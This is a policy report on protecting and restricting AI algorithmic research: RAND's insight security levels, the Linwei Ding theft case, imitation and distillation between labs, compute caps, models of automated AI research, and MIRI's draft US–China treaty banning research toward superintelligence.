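RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for documented cases. They asked participants yes-or-no questions about whether attackers of various strengths could use each technique and whether defenders could stop them, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. They compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences to calculate "gap scores", which they used to find draft security levels that were too weak or too strict.

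The resulting catalogue contains 44 techniques in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights, and the other six were added mostly because people can see a method on a screen, overhear it or explain it to someone else. Participants worried most about human sources. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit careless employees, former staff, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill. Security staff at AI companies raised a newer worry, that an internal coding assistant with access to everything might show employees material they are not allowed to see.

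This is evidence of what specialists believed in 2025, but it doesn't show how often AI methods have leaked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so nobody outside the project can check how far the participants agreed on each technique. Most participants were specialists in security or espionage, and only one listed expertise in AI research. They were well placed to judge how a spy would work, but less so to judge how much a given restriction would slow research.

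### Five levels of protection

The study defines five insight security levels, each intended to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the ones they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data to decide which data to collect next.

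| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the researcher gets her answer | Cost to openness and productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | She reads the full recipe in an internal repository open to all staff | Very small |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team, whose leader sends a summary | Small, though staff no longer share everything freely |
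| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a dishonest insider | A colleague with clearance writes a summary that omits the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | Noticeable: no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency: about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her | Large: limits on travel and remote work, review of publications and social media |
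| 5 | A top-priority state operation: about 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | She does not know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through an administrative office | Severe: no remote work, one compartment per person, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and many developers have probably adopted most of it. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. Above that, a company would probably need government help to vet its staff and to build and certify shielded facilities, some of which take years to complete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe even a level 5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

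Compartments are particularly awkward for AI research because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. In the example, whoever writes the data researcher's summary has to guess what she needs to know. If seeing the full recipe would have led her to a better experiment, neither of them will find out. The workshop participants broadly agreed that strong protection was useful and expensive, but disagreed over whether it was worth the expense. Their professional backgrounds influenced their views. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worthwhile, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential.

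The decision is harder because a company can't wait for an important discovery before it starts building a level 5 facility. Building one takes several years, and rivals may well have found the same thing by then. The company would have to pay for the protection in advance, expecting a steady flow of discoveries worth hiding.

### Theft: the Linwei Ding case

An insider can take a company's secrets without sophisticated tools, as one recent prosecution shows. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the prosecution's total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Meanwhile,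 Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it look as if he were at the office.

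In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage, unlike theft, requires proof of a connection with a foreign state. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors' better evidence of that intention came from autumn 2023, months after the last upload they had relied on.

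On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for such a systematic theft. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

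The case reveals little about the theft of algorithms, although commentators often cite it as an example of AI theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, the software that connects the chips, and the software that coordinates thousands of them, but no method for training models. Ding also took a very large amount of written material, which left a trail for investigators. RAND's third level includes controls on copying and software that detects suspicious transfers, which might have stopped him earlier. These measures would not stop a former employee from describing a training trick to new colleagues in conversation.

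The law also has gaps. American law treats information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued the documents failed this test. The jury disagreed, but it had documents to read. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that an engineer had passed on an idea in conversation. Prosecution is also slow. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, and many AI methods would have lost their value in that time.

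Trade-secret law also protects the owner's property, not the public. Google could have published everything Ding took, or used it for any lawful purpose. A rival that worked out the same designs independently, or by studying a product it had bought, would not have broken that law. The two routes described next do not require stealing a document.

### Imitation: from o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training recipe, but it could not hide the main idea because reasoning was the product's main selling point. OpenAI also announced that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. Competitors knew that the approach worked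 and roughly which methods to try.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 performed nearly as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method, which relied heavily on rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The paper also described approaches that had failed, which can save other researchers wasted work. From then on, OpenAI's secrecy about its own method could do little to stop others from building reasoning models, because one capable group had chosen to publish, as the French physicists had in 1939.

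How DeepSeek arrived at the method is less clear. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek had capable researchers and might have found the method soon anyway. It also had substantial resources. Its well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

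### Distillation: copying what a model can do

Distillation also lets a developer train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Next Web reports that the White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies have begun to use the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about suspected campaigns. This can help because a customer blocked by one company may move to another, and because the companies may need to compare what they have seen to recognize a suspicious pattern.

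These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't examine the account records. If the accusations are accurate, they expose a weakness that compartments and staff vetting cannot fix. Distillation passes on much of what a model can do without revealing how it was trained, so a developer may keep its training method secret and still lose the advantage it gave. The developer can block suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries, or hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but it can rule out distillation by outsiders only by keeping the model to itself and giving up the income from selling access.

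Rivals can discover a secret training method without any contact with the leading developer. They could do so within months, much as academic cryptographers took only a few years to discover independently what GCHQ had kept secret. Security measures reduce theft, and limits on model access reduce imitation, but only restricting research or computing power could delay independent discovery.

The speed at which followers catch up reflects the combined effect of these routes. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models, nearly all of which have open weights, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the figure also gives a rough idea of how long a new level of capability stayed in the hands of the companies that first reached it. It doesn't measure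 how long any particular method stayed secret, because a follower may match a model's scores with a different technique, more compute, or distillation. But it suggests that a government should expect the present degree of secrecy to preserve a lead for months, not years.

### What secrecy does to oversight

Secrecy slows the spread of methods, which may be what a government wants. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP with widely known methods, and one company finds a way to produce it with a fifth of that. While the method stays secret, everyone else still needs 10²⁵ FLOP, so a limit on large training runs restrains them as much as before. Once the method leaks, they need only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit would have to be five times lower to restrain them as much. Secrecy therefore gives the authorities more time to adjust the limit or prepare for the capability.

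The authorities may not know that a company has found a better training method. A company with a secret method can stay under a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and still train, for internal use, a model that would take anyone else 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator who bases thresholds on published methods will set them too high for the developer he should worry about most.

Stricter security makes violations harder to detect, because it limits what the company's own staff can see. An employee who knows only one part of a project may not realise that the whole project breaks a rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include channels and protection for whistleblowers from their second security level upwards, but whistleblowers can report only what they know, and at level 5 most researchers would not know who worked in the neighbouring compartment. From outside, a lawful developer with isolated buildings, restricted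 travel and no publications would look much like a covert project.

Government support at the highest levels might reduce this problem within one country, because the agency that vets the staff and certifies the buildings could also learn what goes on inside them. It would not reassure foreign governments, which would see only that the developer had become harder to observe and had moved closer to its own country's national security agencies.

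Open publication has several advantages. Most of the estimates of algorithmic progress in the first section depend on models, test scores and training details that developers chose to disclose. Regulators can use published methods to see when a threshold has become obsolete, and independent researchers can use them to check a company's claims and look for faults. Publication also helps universities, smaller companies and poorer countries build useful systems at lower cost, and makes it harder for one or two developers to gain a decisive lead unnoticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between wide diffusion and control highly contested, and think the right answer may change as new capabilities appear. For example, a technique that improves medical reasoning carries different risks from one that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction.

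The main argument against publishing a method is that nobody can undo it if the method turns out to be dangerous. That argument is strongest for post-training and inference methods that need little compute, because almost anyone can apply them to a public model. It is weaker for methods that help only in very large training runs, because the need for chips still limits who can use them.

A developer could also keep a method from the public and disclose it confidentially to an overseer, which would slow its spread while keeping the authorities informed. But each official who learns the method might leak it, and an inspector who must understand the whole project needs the broad access that compartmentalization is meant to prevent.

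## Would limits on computing power slow algorithmic research?

A compute cap might delay the independent discoveries that secrecy cannot prevent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The length of the delay would depend on how much compute it takes to develop a new method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this amount from published papers.

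### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that these models or their direct predecessors had used. For each one, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips used. The Transformer's inventors, for example, trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, and their experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

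Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of the nine compute exactly the same result faster, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to find out whether quality would suffer. However, many of them spread a training run over a large number of chips, which researchers needed in order to test them. One of these, ZeRO, divides a model's memory needs among chips. Developing it took hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100s, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Another such technique took the equivalent of almost 500.

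Among the other 27 innovations, the FLOP used in the experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chips became only about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year over the same period, so researchers must also have been spending more on their experiments.

### FLOP caps and hardware caps

A FLOP cap limits how many operations an actor may perform in a given period, for example 10²¹ per month. A government could enforce it by providing compute through a central cloud service, or by requiring chips that count their own operations. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use. Barnett's example is a cap of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would allow five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. Enforcing a hardware cap would require a register of chips and a way to verify their locations.

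Under a hardware cap, a patient team can still perform a great many operations. Suppose that a team may use eight H100s, and that its programs achieve 40% of the chips' maximum speed. In 30 days it can perform

8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2,592,000 s ≈ 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

A FLOP cap of 10²¹ per month would stop the same team in less than four days. But a FLOP cap would still let anyone borrow 50 chips for a few minutes to test a technique like ZeRO, which a hardware cap would prevent.

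Barnett then counted the innovations that researchers could have developed under caps of different sizes. Either a FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a hardware cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

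This count covers a decade in which experiments came to use far more computing power. The table shows the FLOP totals from Barnett's list as running time for the eight-chip team in the example.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (faster processing of long texts) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
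| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory) | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several words at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

Seven of the eight 2024 innovations on the list would have taken the team about eight months or longer. A cap that would hardly have hindered researchers in 2017 would have seriously hindered them by 2024.

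The hardware result is also less reliable than the FLOP result. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the missing figures are mostly for innovations that used the most compute. Nine of the 11 innovations that took more than 5 × 10²² FLOP have no hardware figure. The estimated share of innovations that eight H100s would have allowed is therefore probably too high.

If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will require hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that use negligible FLOP, the median will be about 10²⁴ FLOP. The eight-chip team would need almost ten years to do that much computation. Barnett accepts that caps near these levels might slow research, but points out that they would still be fairly low, at a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

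### What the count leaves out

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because papers report the experiments that worked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its products, and it attributes the other 90% to experiments, many of which are never published. But researchers could have needed less compute than even Barnett's totals, because a team with plenty of chips has little reason to conserve them. Leaving out unpublished experiments makes caps on compute look too weak, while assuming that researchers needed all the compute they used makes caps look too strong. No one has measured which error is larger.

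The list also leaves out methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use only in their closed models, although these companies work at the largest scales. It excludes post-training too, including the methods behind reasoning models. Barnett thinks post-training research may have needed less compute than pre-training research, but he warns that this could change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

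If chips were scarce, researchers would also run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose other problems. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and its final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Josephson. But DeepSeek still used a great deal of compute. Its experiments on multi-head latent attention, one of the methods that made V3 efficient, would have taken eight H100s a year and a half. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can adapt to having fewer chips than its rivals, but that is a much milder constraint than the caps in Barnett's analysis.

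Barnett suggests that strict caps could push researchers towards methods that take little computing power to develop and mainly help small systems. This would be a problem for a government, because better methods for small systems make a fixed cap obsolete.

Finally, his totals include all the runs in a paper, while many proposals limit each training run separately. A per-run limit would restrict research less than a cap of the same size on total FLOP, because a team could still train a hundred models that were each just below the limit.

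### Cheap to discover, expensive to prove

In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues argued that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, which seems to contradict Barnett's conclusion. Barnett estimated how much compute it takes to develop innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much innovations help at different scales of training.

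Gundlach and colleagues measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the performance of a model trained by an old method with compute C, the new method's gain at that scale is f(C). Earlier studies usually treated the gain as a single number for each innovation, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They varied one component of a small Transformer at a time (such as the optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers during training) and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on unseen text. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement,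 but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The scaling experiments repeated the comparison at several model sizes. The team trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four later refinements removed, and LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate for each family. As compute increased, the modern and retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the refinements helped larger models about as much as smaller ones. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the gap between them and the Transformers widened.

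A little algebra shows why such a gap can become enormous. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as a·C^(−α) for LSTMs and as b·C^(−β) for Transformers. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, but grows with compute if β is larger. With an exponent of 0.3, it would double with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating this kind of growth from measurements in small models gave an estimated 350-fold advantage at 2023 budgets.

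The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large scales, and that better settings might narrow the gap. Josephson's team also concluded that the biggest advances bring their benefits only at scale. The evidence for that general claim comes largely from one invention, since Josephson notes that nearly all the examples they found were the Transformer and its derivatives.

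The two findings are still compatible. The Transformer took little compute to invent and clearly outperformed LSTMs even at 2017 scale, but most of its eventual value came from training runs thousands of times larger. A compute cap would not have prevented its invention, but it would have kept developers from getting most of the benefit.

A cap can also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea. A small experiment measures f at small C, but a developer about to start a large run needs to know f at large C. Developers usually train a series of increasingly large models to see whether the advantage holds. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute. The developer must also tune the old method as carefully as the new one at each size, or the comparison will overstate the new method's advantage.

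The Chinchilla correction shows that experiments using little compute can give misleading results. The 2020 analysis that favoured larger models over more data was wrong partly because it relied on small models. Following it wasted little compute at the scales it covered, and the waste became serious only as training runs grew. The experiments that corrected it used about 2,600 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer. Under a strict cap, the field might have kept the wrong rule for much longer, although the error would also have mattered less because training runs would have been smaller.

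How much protection this gives depends on what the government fears. If it wants to slow the most capable systems, a cap limits both the training runs and the experiments needed to improve them. If it fears that small actors will eventually reach a dangerous capability within the cap, limiting experiments offers less protection, because anyone developing a method for runs of 10²² FLOP can test it at full size under a cap of 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress at small scales, which is some reassurance.

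### Could automated researchers do without experiments?

Everything so far concerns human researchers. If AI systems could do the work, a company might run thousands of them, and its supply of ideas and code would grow much faster than its supply of chips. These systems would add little if they spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But if they could replace experiments with better reasoning, holding compute fixed would slow them much less.

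Economists would ask how easily one input can substitute for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as a function of research compute K and cognitive labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can keep increasing F even if K is fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements. The term containing L shrinks towards zero as L grows, so F cannot exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1))·K, however many researchers there are. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to extra labour.

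The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates it for γ = 0.5, with today's pace of progress as 1:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum pace with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

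Whether progress would go on accelerating also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate θ·A^φ·F^λ. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so L grows with A. Growth then becomes explosive at fixed compute under these conditions:

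- if σ > 1, when φ + λ > 1
- if σ = 1, when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1
- if σ < 1, only when φ > 1

They consider the last condition implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58. But frontier models were also growing, so a realistic test of a new method needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically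 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are not good enough to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at all four companies, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure also fits poorly with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

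Davidson's Forethought note argues that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, closer to 1 than most estimates from the wider economy. Those estimates come from settings such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital might vary twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Automated researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

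A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of these, since the largest runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress apparently hasn't slowed. Josephson finds this fair but thinks it overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. Leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a method that works only at scale. If he is right, past progress is weak evidence that researchers restricted to eight chips could keep up the same pace.

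In a note he describes as rough, Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a less optimistic view of progress at fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of research. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 1, holding compute fixed then cuts the return on additional researchers to a third of what it would otherwise be. All their estimates of that return fall below 1, the level needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

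Newer work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates very roughly, for September 2026, that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated effect since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, though it seems to be increasing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations with fixed compute. However, its model uses compute only to run the automated researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for their experiments, so the result is weak evidence about whether such a shortage would stop the acceleration.

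A compute cap would also limit automated researchers, because they run on chips. If AI does nearly all research labour and a government cuts a developer's total compute to a tenth, both K and L fall to a tenth in Whitfill and Wu's model, and so does F, whatever the value of σ. Progress then slows tenfold if λ is 1 and about threefold if λ is 0.5. A cap on all compute would therefore slow automated research even if labour were an excellent substitute for experiments.

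The value of σ becomes crucial if the cap covers training and experiments but exempts the chips that run finished models. A government might want this exemption so that customers can keep using AI. If σ is well above 1, a developer could use the exempt chips to run more automated researchers and make up for many of the missing experiments. The exemption would do little harm if σ is near zero.

Experiments and surveys could provide better evidence on σ. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of human researchers. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

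## A draft US–China agreement that bans some AI research

A government that limits only computing power leaves developers free to look for methods that need less of it. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would restrict both computing power and research into such methods. No government has adopted it, and the team accepts that the political will does not exist today. But the draft is a full legal text that sets out institutions, definitions and duties, so readers can examine how a research ban might work in practice.

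The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI so superior to humans in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods. The United States and China would found a coalition that other countries could join. The two founders would form its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either founder.

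An earlier version gave most inspections to a central international agency. The November text leaves them largely to the American and Chinese governments, including their intelligence services, and uses the Technical Body to coordinate the work. It also adds a list of approved training methods.

### Limits on training

| Computing power used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
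| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the Technical Body authorises an exception |

The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. It is that low partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. The agreement limits post-training separately because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them but can forbid large modifications. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

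Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility open to monitoring. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore easily exceed the lower threshold, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical.

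Before a run in the monitored range, the developer must submit all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They must also check that the code uses only methods on the approved list. A new method is therefore forbidden in any sizeable run until the Technical Body approves it. The list would limit a method's use even if the research ban failed to prevent its discovery. An unlisted method in the code would also be evidence of restricted research, although the developer would have good reason to hide it.

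### Why the drafters would restrict research too

The drafters doubt that limits on chips and training could last on their own. They assume that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, which weakens any fixed threshold. The higher estimates of that rate would strengthen their case. They also cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the assumed rate. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar jump. Finally, researchers might find an approach to AI unlike today's neural networks that needs far fewer chips.

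In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Besides continued algorithmic progress, he rates four of them "almost impossible" to reverse:

- new approaches to AI, or large gains from letting models work longer on each problem
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can operate without human help.

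His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help build a dangerous successor. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can run the finished model on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. It is therefore much easier to stop a dangerous model before training than to contain it afterwards.

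Barnett rates the failure of research restrictions as only "difficult" to reverse, but such a failure could lead directly to new algorithms and new approaches to AI, which would remain even if the ban were restored. He attributes failure mainly to two political causes: states refusing international verification and states being unwilling to punish violations. Researchers might also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. He bases his ratings on judgement rather than measurement. Barnett works at MIRI and bases his analysis on the draft agreement, so his paper explains the reasoning behind the agreement but is not independent support for it.

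### What the agreement forbids and who decides

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make violations of the agreement harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP limits
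- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research for a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

A Research Controls division within the Technical Body would classify restricted research as either "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and let the division review it. A state could not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and would have to prevent anyone in its territory from conducting it. The list is long so that it covers projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

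Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and revise it as the field changed. In an urgent case, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, could extend the ban immediately. The extension would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could end it. Article VIII relies on the revision procedure in Article III, but the list of articles covered by that procedure omits Article VIII. This is probably a drafting error, but it is a serious one because people could go to prison for breaking the rule.

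Under Article IX, a domestic agency in each state must punish violations, keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields so that they know the rules, and provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Each state would set its own penalties, which must be proportionate and strong enough to deter violations. The drafters cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. A less punitive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

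A researcher who accidentally discovered a far more efficient training method and reported it, as the law would require, would be informing the two governments best able to exploit it. The national agency must share each report with the Research Controls division, and Article X requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Article IX does not make clear whether prompt reporting would protect the researcher from punishment.

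### Three borderline projects

An engineer might write a faster inference kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out one of the operations needed to run a finished model. The first category in Article VIII concerns training methods, so the kernel seems legal, but according to the drafters' notes, the ban would need to cover advances in inference as well. The kernel might also speed up training. If it raised the performance of an unmonitored cluster from 50% to 75% of the chips' maximum speed, 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in sixteen months instead of two years. This would weaken the limit on hardware without reducing the number of operations needed to train a model, which might be enough to make the work restricted. "Controlled" seems the most likely classification, and it would put a good deal of routine engineering under government supervision.

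Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to find out whether it is safe. Suppose a team learns to identify parts of a model that contribute nothing, then discovers that removing them early halves the cost of training. Article VIII covers research based on its effect and has no general exemption for safety work. The exceptions for safety evaluations apply to the limits on training runs. The team could not have known the effect before doing the experiment, so it could report the result as an accidental discovery. Publishing the safety findings would then be a problem if any competent reader could work out the saving from them.

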